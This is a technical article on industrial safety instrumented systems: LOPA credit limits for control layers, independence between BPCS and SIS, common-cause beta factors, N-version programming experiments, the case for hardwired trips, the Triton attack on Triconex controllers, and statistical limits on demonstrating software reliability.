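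The tubes often take many minutes or longer to fail, so some plants delay the trip and let the BPCS first turn the fuel down to a small flame that cannot damage the tubes. If the flow recovers, the plant avoids a shutdown. The trip still acts after the delay if the BPCS does nothing.

The 2003 edition limits the risk reduction factor for such a layer to "below 10" and requires full compliance with the standard for any claim above 10, so neither rule covers a factor of exactly 10. The 2016 edition allows a factor of up to and including 10, as most LOPA procedures had done since the early 1990s, according to Marszal. Like the limit on the failure rate, this limit is set where SIL 1 begins.

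Some control layers may well reduce risk by more than a factor of ten. *Errata LOPA Table 6.4 Page 96*, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' book on LOPA, gives a PFD range of 0.01 to 0.1 for a BPCS layer, but the book uses 0.1 for screening. The limit reflects how little evidence a plant is required to produce about its BPCS, so the plant can claim no more for an advanced controller, with or without AI, than for a simple loop.

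Under the 2016 guidance, claiming even a factor of ten requires a written specification of the protective function, a reliability analysis or a record of earlier use, controlled access, and a check after any change that could affect the function. Switching the function to manual counts as a bypass, so someone must approve it and arrange a substitute first.

An operator's response to an alarm is also limited to a factor of ten. The 2003 guidance requires a documented response, enough time to carry it out and a trained operator. The alarm's sensor also needs to be separate from those used by the trip and by the control loop that might cause the demand, so PIC-1's alarm at 3.5 bar does not qualify.

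### How many control layers may count

A plant could try to get around the limit by claiming several BPCS layers, each with a factor of ten. The 2003 edition does not explicitly forbid this and only notes that the BPCS may also have started the event. The 2016 edition allows at most one BPCS layer if a BPCS failure started the event, and at most two otherwise.

Suppose the fired heater loses flow because its flow control loop has failed. The BPCS also runs the minimum-fire function and a high tube temperature alarm, but the plant may count only one of them. In practice it has to count the alarm, because the minimum-fire function normally uses the same flow measurement as the failed loop. If the flow stops because a pump with a simple on-off switch in the field has failed, the plant may count both.

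Marszal defends the limit of two with fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of component failures and accounts for shared parts. Suppose two layers share only a processor, which is in a failed state on 0.2% of demands, while the separate parts of each layer fail on 8%. Both layers then fail on about 0.08² + 0.002 = 0.0084 of demands, which reduces risk by a factor of about 120. Adding a third layer on the same processor lowers the failure fraction to 0.08³ + 0.002, or about 0.0025, a factor of only 400. The processor now causes most of the failures, and adding more layers could not raise the factor above 500.

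His rule of thumb is that two BPCS layers may share a processor but need separate transmitters, input cards, output cards and final elements. The IEC guidance is stricter when the BPCS caused the event. In its example, a flow loop fails and a pressure loop with its own controller opens a vent. The guidance also calls for a quantitative analysis of common causes whenever a plant relies on the BPCS twice in one event.

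Adding a backup controller does not satisfy these rules. Many control systems have a second processor that takes over when the first one fails. According to a note in the 2016 edition, the two are not independent, because they share parts such as the firmware and the circuit that transfers control. The second processor also takes over only after the system detects a failure, so it stays on standby if the first keeps running but sends the wrong output.

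The 2016 edition is stricter still when all the instruments together must reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000. If other measures cannot lower that requirement, the plant must calculate the effect of common-cause failures among the instruments, whereas a qualitative check would otherwise be enough. Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor where only instruments can stop a runaway reaction from releasing hydrogen and hydrocarbons. Hardwired trips count towards the total, so replacing a PLC with relays does not avoid the calculation.

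### The calculation for V-1

Suppose the company tightens its target for V-1 from one fatal accident in 100,000 years to one in 500,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. With the same figures as before for PIC-1 and the relief valve, the accident frequency without a trip is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

The trip has to supply a factor of 0.001 / 0.000002 = 500, which is in SIL 2.

The company could reduce this requirement by adding a second pressure loop, PIC-2, that opens a vent to the flare before the pressure reaches the trip limit. PIC-2 has its own transmitter, controller and vent valve. It qualifies as one BPCS layer with a factor of 10, so the frequency without the trip falls to 0.0001 per year. PSHH-1 then needs a factor of only 50, which is in SIL 1. The plant might be able to use fewer proof tests or cheaper components.

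To save money, an engineer might program the vent logic into the same controller as PIC-1. Suppose this controller causes a fifth of PIC-1's failures, and PIC-1's transmitter and valve cause the rest. The vent logic would always fail when the controller caused the event, and would fail one time in ten otherwise. Its average PFD would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, a factor of about 3.6. If the vent logic also used PIC-1's transmitter, it would also fail whenever the transmitter caused the event. The table shows the results with a SIL 1 trip that provides a factor of 50.

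| Design of the vent function | Factor it supplies | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fully separate from PIC-1 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| In PIC-1's controller | 3.6 on average | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dependent on whichever part failed | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the worst case, the accident frequency is ten times the target. If the analyst entered 0.1 for the vent function in all three cases, the LOPA worksheet would look the same, so someone has to check the wiring and the controller allocation as well as the arithmetic. Marszal says that many companies have a small group of instrument engineers do this after the LOPA meetings.

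### What "separate and independent" covers

Both editions require the SIS to be "separate and independent" from the BPCS unless the plant qualifies the BPCS to the safety standard. But they then limit the separation to what is needed to avoid compromising the SIS. In a third Kenexis episode, Marszal calls this backpedalling. He also sees virtually no reason to qualify the BPCS instead, since every set point change would then need formal approval.

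The 2003 edition forbids using one device for both control and a trip if its failure would upset control and so cause a demand on the trip, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. The 2016 edition forbids this only if the failure could both cause a demand and disable the trip, with the same exception.

Shared sensors are a common example. Suppose PIC-1 and PSHH-1 both used the transmitter PT-2, and PT-2 froze at 2.9 bar. PIC-1 would keep opening its valve to bring the pressure up to 3 bar, because the reading would never change. The trip would also read 2.9 bar and would not act, leaving only the relief valve to limit the pressure.

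Under the 2003 guidance, the analyst judges such a case by multiplying the dangerous failure rate of the shared device by the PFD of the remaining layers, leaving out the trip. If PT-2 fails dangerously at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.0044 times a year, the relief valve brings the accident rate down to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, 22 times the company's target. Even with a fully separate vent loop, the rate would be twice the target.

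The guidance therefore says that a shared sensor seldom meets the requirements even at SIL 1, and that SIL 2 and above normally need separate sensors. The BPCS may still receive a copy of the trip transmitter's signal through an isolator. Comparing that signal with the one from PIC-1's own transmitter can reveal that one of the transmitters has drifted.

Similar rules apply to valves. PSHH-1 has to protect against PIC-1's control valve sticking open, among other events, so it would make no sense for the trip to use the same valve. Where a shared valve is acceptable, the SIS must be able to override the BPCS. Designers usually do this by placing the trip's solenoid at the actuator, where it can remove the air regardless of the controller's output.

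Whether wiring needs to be separated depends on how the trip works. A technician who disconnects a wire in an energize-to-trip circuit can disable the trip without noticing, so the guidance suggests separate cables and junction boxes. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit such as PSHH-1's, the same mistake shuts down the plant, so people notice it.

A network connection between the BPCS and the SIS is allowed if it cannot impair the trips. The 2016 edition requires the plant to confirm that data from the BPCS arrive correctly, for example by letting the BPCS write only to specific variables in the SIS. Engineers must also test that the trips still work when the network is overloaded. Operators often see SIS information on BPCS screens, so false data on those screens must not compromise safety.

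Identical devices can fail in the same way even when they are separate. The 2003 guidance accepts the same technology for the BPCS and the SIS up to SIL 3, but the 2016 guidance accepts it only up to SIL 2. Different technologies share fewer systematic faults, but technicians may make more mistakes with unfamiliar equipment. Using two makes of transmitter adds little protection if both connect to the vessel through the same type of narrow pipe, because the same deposit can plug both pipes.

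The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists the five reasons the 2016 guidance gives for separation. Separation reduces common cause and systematic failures, and it makes the SIS easier to secure against unauthorised access. It leaves engineers free to change the BPCS, simplifies the validation and assessment of the SIS, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound. The last three reasons would still apply even if a supplier could prove that control software never disturbs a trip on the same processor. Plants change their control programs far more often than their trips, and with shared equipment each change raises the question of whether the trip still works.

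### The beta factor

Separate devices can still share some causes of failure. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's dangerous failures also disables the other channels. The earlier calculation for two SIL 2 trips on V-1 used this model with β at 5%.

Take two identical channels, either of which can trip the plant. Each develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ, and technicians test both every T hours. The PFD of the pair is approximately

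PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2.

The first term covers two separate faults that happen to overlap. Its divisor is 3 because the chance that both channels have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test, and the average of t² between 0 and T is T²/3. The second term treats common-cause failures like failures of a single channel.

For λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, a single channel has a PFD of about 0.0088, which is a risk reduction factor of 114. The table gives the results for a pair of channels.

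| β | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 9,800 |
| 1% | 0.00019 | 5,300 |
| 5% | 0.00053 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 0.00096 | 1,000 |

When β is 5%, common causes account for more than four fifths of the PFD. Adding the second channel can reduce the PFD by at most a factor of 1/β, here 20, however reliable the two channels are. Adding a third identical channel does not raise that limit.

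Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of design and maintenance practices, so the result depends partly on judgement. The model also works best for similar channels within one layer. For dependencies between different layers, the IEC guidance suggests a fault tree, in which an analyst can directly enter the failure rate of, for example, a shared power supply.

The 2003 guidance puts the PFD of a software-based SIS with spare channels throughout at about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems would give more than ten million, which the guidance calls incorrect because the systems share technology, specification, programmers and maintenance staff.

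The guidance considers it more feasible to combine the software-based SIS with a simple relay system that has one switch, one valve and a risk reduction factor of 130. Multiplying the two systems' factors gives about 430,000, though the guidance warns that common causes of failure will reduce this. Even a cause that disabled both systems on only one demand in 100,000 would cut the combined factor to about 80,000.

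### Do separately written programs fail independently?

IEC 61508 lets two SC 2 logic solvers with different programs count together as SC 3, which makes sense only if separate programmers tend to make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 Pascal programs, each of which had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further cases and compared the results with those of an extensively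 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more programs failed in over half of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed in two of them.

Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student covered only one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed every time the second did. The common failures involved programs from both universities. The participant with the most real-time programming experience also made mistakes that others made.

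Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that the acceptance tests were too few and the programs too small, and that their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had never tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

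The best evidence in the dispute is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a later experiment led by NASA. According to Knight and Leveson, the 20 programs were written at four universities using a development method close to the one their critics favoured, and one of those critics took part in the analysis. The programs again did not fail independently.

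Neither experiment shows that a second or third program is useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed in 0.0007 of cases on average, and a group of three with majority voting failed in 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. The individual failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently. A beta factor of about 6% would produce the observed result, but this figure may not apply to other programs. Knight and Leveson restrict their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines.

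The finding applies most directly to two logic solvers programmed from the same trip specification. PIC-1 and PSHH-1 do different jobs, so their programs are less likely to share a coding mistake. Both can still rest on the same wrong assumption about the process, such as how fast the pressure can rise. But PSHH-1 compares one number with a limit, which leaves far less room for error than a program that does geometry on radar data.

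Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Interest in N-version programming has nevertheless returned. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program with language models. This removes the old objection about cost, but the extra versions help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

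### From separate boxes to shared ones

Suppliers were connecting control and safety systems more closely while the standards' rules on dependence were becoming stricter. The 61508 Association distinguishes the following designs.

| Architecture | What the BPCS and SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; often different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
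| Common | The logic solver, and sometimes the equipment racks |

Older safety instrumented systems (SIS) were typically air-gapped from the control system. By 2017 plants were increasingly integrating the two, but few ran both on a shared logic solver. An integrated SIS still has its own logic solver and its own input and output modules.

Suppliers of integrated systems can reasonably argue that integration helps them guard against common-cause failures. In an air-gapped plant, engineers often assume that two suppliers will have made different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's results call that kind of assumption into question. A single supplier knows both designs, can deliberately use different hardware and software in them, and can have an outside body certify the result. Suppliers can also have the safety devices check every message themselves, so that they detect faults in the ordinary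 network. Integrated systems may also offer better diagnostics.

A certificate for the equipment does not cover the people who configure it. In an integrated or common system, the same engineer may program both PIC-1 and PSHH-1 and enter the same wrong pressure range in each. The Association therefore recommends separate teams where possible, with separate documents and test procedures for the SIS. In an air-gapped plant with two contractors, much of this separation exists without planning.

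The shared engineering workstation is another weak point, because someone adjusting a control loop on it can also reach the trip logic. Suppliers normally add access protection against accidental changes, and a plant can still buy a separate workstation for each. The Association also warns that the risk of cyberattack increases with integration.

The common architecture is the hardest to justify. The code for PIC-1 and PSHH-1 may run on the same processor, where only software keeps them apart. The Association accepts that this may have advantages in some circumstances but says the plant may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. For V-1, the plant would have to show that no fault in PIC-1's program can delay PSHH-1 or overwrite its 3.75 bar limit, and that this remains true after every change to PIC-1. With separate logic solvers, an engineer can modify PIC-1's program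 without touching the processor or memory that PSHH-1 uses.

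## The case for keeping some trips hardwired

A separate logic solver isolates PSHH-1 from PIC-1's program, but a safety PLC has its own program and a workstation that can change it. Some engineers therefore want at least one trip against each of the worst hazards to contain no software. A plant can run most of its trips on safety PLCs and add a simple hardwired circuit wherever a failure to trip could kill people.

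### What a relay circuit offers

PSHH-1's trip relay can fail in only a few ways. A burnt-out coil, a loose terminal or a dirty contact interrupts the current to the solenoid, so ESDV-1 closes. The dangerous failures are a welded contact and a mechanism that jams in the closed position. A fuse rated well below the contact's limit makes welding less likely, and a second relay in series can still break the circuit if the first one sticks. A PLC can fail in many more ways, which is why it is usually rated type B.

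Solid-state logic has no program either, but it lacks the relay's strong tendency to fail towards a trip. A transistor can fail either conducting or non-conducting, and one that fails conducting keeps the solenoid energized, which prevents the trip. Solid-state logic built for safety therefore needs special circuits, such as ones that pass power only while a pulsed signal keeps arriving.

A person can also check a small relay circuit completely. With one contact, PSHH-1 has two states, and a technician can try both in a minute. Each further contact doubles the number of combinations, so ten contacts give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. The advantage therefore comes from the circuit's small size rather than its use of relays. A mechanical pressure switch contains no code, but even a small programmable device that does a more complex version of the same job can contain a lot. The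 Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, describes a smart sensor with 16,000 lines of code for its sensor functions and another 100,000 for digital communication.

To change the logic of a relay circuit, someone has to open the cabinet and move a wire. People do this by mistake, but only on site and one circuit at a time, and the next inspector can find the moved wire. An engineer or an intruder at a workstation in another building can reprogram many safety PLCs in one evening.

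The last argument for hardwired trips is diversity. Two makes of PLC may contain different programs with similar mistakes, as the N-version experiments showed, whereas a relay shares no operating system, compiler or programming tool with any PLC. But the relay and the PLC may still follow the same specification, including its mistakes. The Task Force therefore wants diverse systems to differ in function wherever possible, for example by tripping a reactor on temperature in one system and on pressure in the other. It also suggests that at least one use a simple function, such as a comparison with a fixed limit.

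### Where the rules require or favour it

IEC 61511 comes closest to a hardwiring rule in its requirement for a manual shutdown that bypasses the logic solver. For PSHH-1, this could be a push button with its contact in the solenoid's supply, between the PLC and the valve. Pressing it would close ESDV-1 even if the PLC had frozen.

The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards lets a plant's own engineers omit the separate manual trip button if they say so in the safety requirements. The button also works through the same valve as the automatic trip, and it helps only if an operator notices the problem in time. Operators usually read the pressure from a screen on the basic process control system (BPCS). If the screen shows 3 bar when the vessel is at 4.5 bar, they won't know to press the button.

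Codes for fuel-burning equipment go further. If the flame in a boiler goes out while fuel keeps flowing, the furnace can fill with an explosive mixture. As of its 2023 edition, the US boiler code NFPA 85 allows a programmable system to determine when to stop all the fuel, an action known as a master fuel trip, but an electromechanical relay must carry out the trip by shutting off all the required equipment together. The operator also has a switch that acts directly on the relay, so a boiler with modern burner software still has a way to cut off the fuel that does not depend on the software.

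A committee agenda from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) shows how hardwiring can make operation awkward. NFPA's code requires a master fuel trip to switch off the electrostatic precipitator, a high-voltage device that removes ash from the flue gas. One of the code's diagrams could be read as requiring this connection to be hardwired from the trip relays. But another clause lets operators return a single component to service once they have purged it, and a precipitator wired to the relays could not be returned to service separately. A programmer could add that exception in software in a few minutes, though people who prefer relays worry about software because it is so easy to change.

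NFPA 86, the code for ovens and furnaces, has moved towards software. Emerson's *Simplifying Burner Management System Architecture* says that since the 2019 edition the logic solver may handle the manual shutdown button, which previously needed a separate relay. The logic solver must be made for burner management or rated for SIL 2. Emerson sells such a product and presents the change as a welcome simplification, but someone who wants a shutdown path free of software would see it as a loss.

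Nuclear regulators give the clearest support for keeping some trips hardwired. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software treats with "extreme caution" any claim that a single software-based system has a PFD below 10⁻⁴. This makes SIL 4, as the process standards define it, very hard to justify for one computer. Designers cannot avoid the limit by combining weak systems, because the Task Force does not accept four computer-based systems with a PFD of 0.1 each as a substitute for one with a PFD of 10⁻⁴. Where a reactor needs two diverse safety systems and one is computer-based, the Task Force recommends considering a simple, non-computer-based system for the other.

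The recommendation to use a non-computerised second system is a "should", which most members support but not all of them apply systematically. It is therefore weaker than the limit on claims, a "shall" that all the members agreed on. The Task Force also assumed that digital technology has become inescapable in many situations, and it did not consider whether using it is appropriate. Where computers are used, it requires safety programs and fixed data to be kept in read-only memory so that nobody can change them while the system is running, which gives a computer some of the relay's resistance to tampering.

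### The Triton attack

In 2017 a plant in Saudi Arabia shut down twice because of malware in its safety controllers. Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast. The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, was written for the Triconex, a safety PLC from Schneider Electric. According to Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems*, more than 15,000 sites use Triconex systems.

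Rob Lee of the security firm Dragos says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014. The same article reports a talk by Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack. He said the plant had a secure design on paper, with a buffer zone between the office network and the control network, but its firewall was badly configured and the attackers passed through it.

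They then reached both layers of protection. According to the US indictment, summarised in Arabian Reseller's *US Charges Four Russian Cyber Attackers Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2022), they planted backdoors on computers in the plant's distributed control system, its BPCS, including one that controlled sulfur recovery and burner management. They also studied the results of past safety exercises, the planned emergency response and the exact model of the safety controllers. They used the compromised computers to install Triton on the controllers.

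A Triconex has a physical key switch on its front panel, which engineers turn to "program" to load new logic. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports Dragos's finding that the key was in that position during the attack. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that once the malware was in place, the attackers could read and alter the controller's memory in any key position.

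Early accounts mainly blamed how the plant had set up its equipment. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) said the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. CISA's later analysis describes a flaw in certain firmware versions that gave the malware full control, so both the product and the installation had weaknesses.

The first shutdown happened on a Saturday evening in June, and nobody recognised it as an attack. Gutmanis blames Schneider for treating it as a mechanical fault, which gave the attackers two more months. Schneider answers that the customer had removed the processors from one controller and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that the loss of power had cleared their memory. The evidence was lost with the memory, and the laboratory found nothing wrong with the processors.

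In August six controllers tripped, and this time the investigators found the malware. According to the security company FireEye, cited in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*, the controllers have redundant processors that compare their application code. The comparison failed a validation check, and the controllers went to their safe state and shut the process down.

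The attackers probably did not want a shutdown. FireEye's researchers, quoted by TechTarget, point out that the attackers could have caused one with a simple halt command. Instead, they tried several times to install working logic, which suggests they had a further aim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Gutmanis thinks the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide.

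### What Triton means for separation

Petro Rabigh had dedicated safety controllers, so the attack did not depend on a shared processor. It went through the network connections and computers around the controllers. The separation clauses in IEC 61511 mostly deal with faults, but an intruder can deliberately open PIC-1's valve and disable PSHH-1 in the same minute. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two layers is then meaningless, because one person has chosen to make both fail. CISA warns that people could be harmed if an attacker degraded the control and safety systems together and the plant had no other safeguards.

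Defenders of safety PLCs can point to Triton as well. The controllers' self-checks stopped the plant twice without human help, and two ordinary precautions might have kept the attackers out. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove and secure the key and to display an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode. This advice is sound, but people would have to follow it for decades. CISA also found that the controller's own access restrictions would not stop an attacker who had taken over the programming workstation.

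The self-checks are less reassuring than they first appear, because they caught a mistake that the attackers may not repeat. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports an FBI warning that the attackers returned after August to collect information on how the plant had responded. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries.

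Building Triton took a long time and detailed knowledge of the controllers, but samples of the malware are now public. CISA warns that another group could use them to build a similar attack or to target other systems.

### Safeguards that nobody can hack

In cyber-informed engineering, an approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers assume that some attacks will succeed and design the plant so that those attacks cannot cause the worst consequences. Methods include simplifying the design and adding physical limits that hold whatever a computer does, such as a pipe too narrow to carry a dangerous flow. The US Department of Energy adopted a national strategy for the approach in 2022.

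Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone turned this idea into a review method in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019). In a process hazard analysis (PHA), a plant's engineers list possible accidents with their causes and safeguards. For each cause on the list, the reviewers ask whether an attacker could trigger it over a network and also disable every safeguard. If so, the team either sets a stricter security requirement for the equipment or adds a safeguard that cannot be hacked, such as a relief valve, check valve, mechanical overspeed trip or simple relay circuit.

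On V-1, an attacker could open PIC-1's valve, silence its alarm and disable a programmable PSHH-1, but the relief valve would still work. The review would probably accept this. The fired heater from the discussion of control layers is a harder case, because a relief valve does not keep the heater's tubes from overheating when the flow stops, and both the minimum-fire function and the fuel trip may be software. A hardwired low-flow trip would still protect the tubes if an attacker disabled both functions.

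V-1 can also show how much a hardwired trip adds. Suppose the plant installs a mechanical pressure switch set at 3.9 bar, with its contact in series with the safety PLC's output to the solenoid. Either device can now close ESDV-1. Take a PFD of 0.01 for the switch and, as before, 0.002 for PT-2, 0.0001 for the PLC, 0.006 for ESDV-1 and 0.01 for the relief valve, and assume that they fail independently. With the switch in place, the trip fails on an ordinary demand if the valve fails or if both sensing paths fail:

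0.006 + (0.0021 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0060.

If an attacker has disabled the PLC, the trip depends on the switch and the valve, so its PFD is about 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016. Multiplying that by the relief valve's PFD gives the chance that excess pressure gets past all the safeguards.

| Design | Ordinary demand | Attacker has disabled the PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Safety PLC and relief valve | 0.000081 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a hardwired pressure switch | 0.000060 | 0.00016 |

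On ordinary demands the switch removes only about a quarter of the risk, because ESDV-1 accounts for most of it. Under attack the switch reduces the risk by a factor of about 60. A standard SIL calculation covers only ordinary demands (the middle column), so it gives the designer little reason to pay for the switch. The case for the switch depends almost entirely on the plant's estimate of how likely an attack is, and nobody has a good attack rate on which to base that estimate.

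A safeguard that can't be hacked also needs enough capacity to handle what an attacker might do elsewhere in the plant. Engineers size a relief valve for particular events, such as one control valve sticking open. Someone in control of the BPCS could open several valves at once and block the outlet, and the resulting flow might exceed the relief valve's capacity.

### The reply from the programmable side

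The main weakness of a relay is the hidden fault, such as a welded contact that nobody notices until the next test. Some safety relays have mechanically linked contacts, so that a monitoring contact cannot close if the main one has welded. The linkage reveals the fault only when the relay is supposed to release, which may happen just once a year in an idle trip. The pressure switch on V-1 can also hide a fault because it gives no reading between trips, whereas operators can compare PT-2's signal with that of PIC-1's transmitter all day.

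A safety PLC can find many of its own faults within seconds or minutes, but these diagnostics are much less useful if the plant leaves the alarm unresolved for a month. If PSHH-1 has only one channel, the 2003 text requires the plant either to go to a safe state or to repair the fault within the time assumed in the PFD calculation. During the repair, other measures must provide at least as much risk reduction as the trip did.

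Self-testing can introduce a fault. The Task Force warns that if every channel runs the same test software, one design mistake in it could disable them all. A relay circuit has no test software, so it is not exposed to this common-cause failure.

Wiring errors become a serious problem once the logic is more than a few contacts. Suppose PSHH-1 used three pressure relays, A, B and C, and had to trip when any two of them sensed high pressure. The circuit needs six contacts in three parallel branches (A with B, A with C, and B with C), and the solenoid stays energized as long as one branch is closed. If an electrician wires a second A contact in place of the B contact in the first branch, A alone can keep the solenoid energized. The trip then fails when B and C sense high pressure but A is stuck at normal, a case the voting was meant to cover. A test that raises all three signals together will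 not reveal the error. In a safety PLC, the contractor would instead pick a tested voting block from the library.

Besides voting, burner systems have to purge the furnace for a set time, light the igniters in order, and check for a flame at each step. Building this from relays and timers takes many components, and every change means new drawings, rewiring and another full test. Emerson says its safety system can cut the commissioning time for each sensor from about two hours to five minutes. For 200 sensors, that would be about 17 hours instead of 400. Even a much smaller saving than this vendor's figure would matter to a large plant.

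Hardware without software is also getting harder to buy. According to the Task Force, smart sensors and actuators are replacing conventional ones, and a supplier may even switch a product from conventional to smart without the customer realising. The Task Force therefore requires nuclear operators to have purchasing procedures that catch such changes. Without similar checks, a chemical plant could order a spare part for its hardwired trip and receive one that contains a microprocessor.

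### What the failure figures can settle

In the IEC guidance figures from the discussion of common causes, a software-based SIS has a PFD of about 0.0003 and a simple relay system has a PFD of about 0.0077. These figures do not compare the two technologies fairly, because the relay system has no spare switch or valve, while the software-based system has spares throughout. Most of the gap could come from the field devices.

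For the logic solver alone, the result depends on how often the PLC fails dangerously compared with the relay circuit, and on what share of the PLC's dangerous failures its diagnostics detect. Suppose a relay circuit fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour and all of these failures stay hidden. A PLC has far more components, so assume it fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the relay circuit's rate. The table uses λT/2 with a yearly test.

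| Logic solver | Hidden dangerous failures per hour | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Relay circuit | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00044 |
| PLC, diagnostics detect 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00088 |
| PLC, diagnostics detect 95% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00044 |
| PLC, diagnostics detect 99% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00009 |

In general, a PLC with r times as many dangerous failures as the relay circuit must detect more than 1 − 1/r of them to outperform it. A good safety PLC can plausibly do this, but a general-purpose PLC may not. ESDV-1's 0.006 is again larger than all four results, so random hardware failure is a poor reason to choose either technology for a simple trip.

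When a nuclear plant replaces older hardware with a computer system that has enough redundancy, the Task Force suggests that the regulator may ask whether the new system's probability of a common-mode failure is equal to or lower than that of the old hardware. If two channels run the same program, that probability includes software faults, so the plant needs a way to estimate how often the program will fail.

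## Whether the claimed reliability of software can be demonstrated

The PFD of 0.0081 calculated earlier for a programmable PSHH-1 covers only random hardware failures and not faults in the program, because IEC 61511 mostly leaves systematic failures to qualitative judgement. The upper limit for SIL 2 is 0.01, so the program can add only about 0.0019 before the trip falls to SIL 1. If the program failed on one demand in a hundred, the true PFD would be about 0.018, which is SIL 1, but the calculated figure would still be 0.0081.

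Engineers who accept programmable trips consider a certificate of systematic capability enough to justify leaving the program out of the failure probability calculation. Their critics want evidence that the program fails as rarely as the SIL requires.

A program can have a PFD even though it does not fail at random. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive from its surroundings in an unpredictable order, so a faulty program appears to fail at random. Suppose PSHH-1's program ignores a high reading that arrives during a memory self-test, and one demand in 500 arrives at such a moment. The program's PFD is then 0.002. This figure also depends on the plant, because on a vessel where the pressure stays high for longer, the next reading might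 trip the plant in time and the same fault would do no harm.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, and engineers test it on n demands drawn at random from those the plant will produce, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

For 99% confidence that a program's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no worse than p, engineers choose the number of tests, n, so that a program with a PFD of exactly p would pass them all only 1% of the time. The probability of passing them all is about e^(−np), and setting this to 0.01 gives n = ln(100)/p, or about 4.6/p. For 95% confidence, n is about 3/p.

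| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Duration at 99%, one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 8 hours |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 32 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 319 days |

To show that the probability of PSHH-1's program failing on demand stays below 0.0019, engineers need about 2,400 tests, which take 40 hours on a test rig. Real demands could not supply this evidence, because V-1 has one about every ten years and a single vessel would need about 24,000 years to accumulate that many.

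In continuous mode, hours of operation take the place of demands. Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 46 million failure-free hours, which is more than 5,000 years for one device or about five years for a thousand.

The same calculation appears in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which IEC offers as guidance for existing software such as operating systems, compilers and library blocks. In the 2000 edition, the annex lists 460 failure-free demands for SIL 1, 4,600 for SIL 2, 46,000 for SIL 3 and 460,000 for SIL 4, at 99% confidence. Each number corresponds to the strictest PFD in its level. A trip that needs a risk reduction factor of only 100, like the original PSHH-1, would need 460 such demands.

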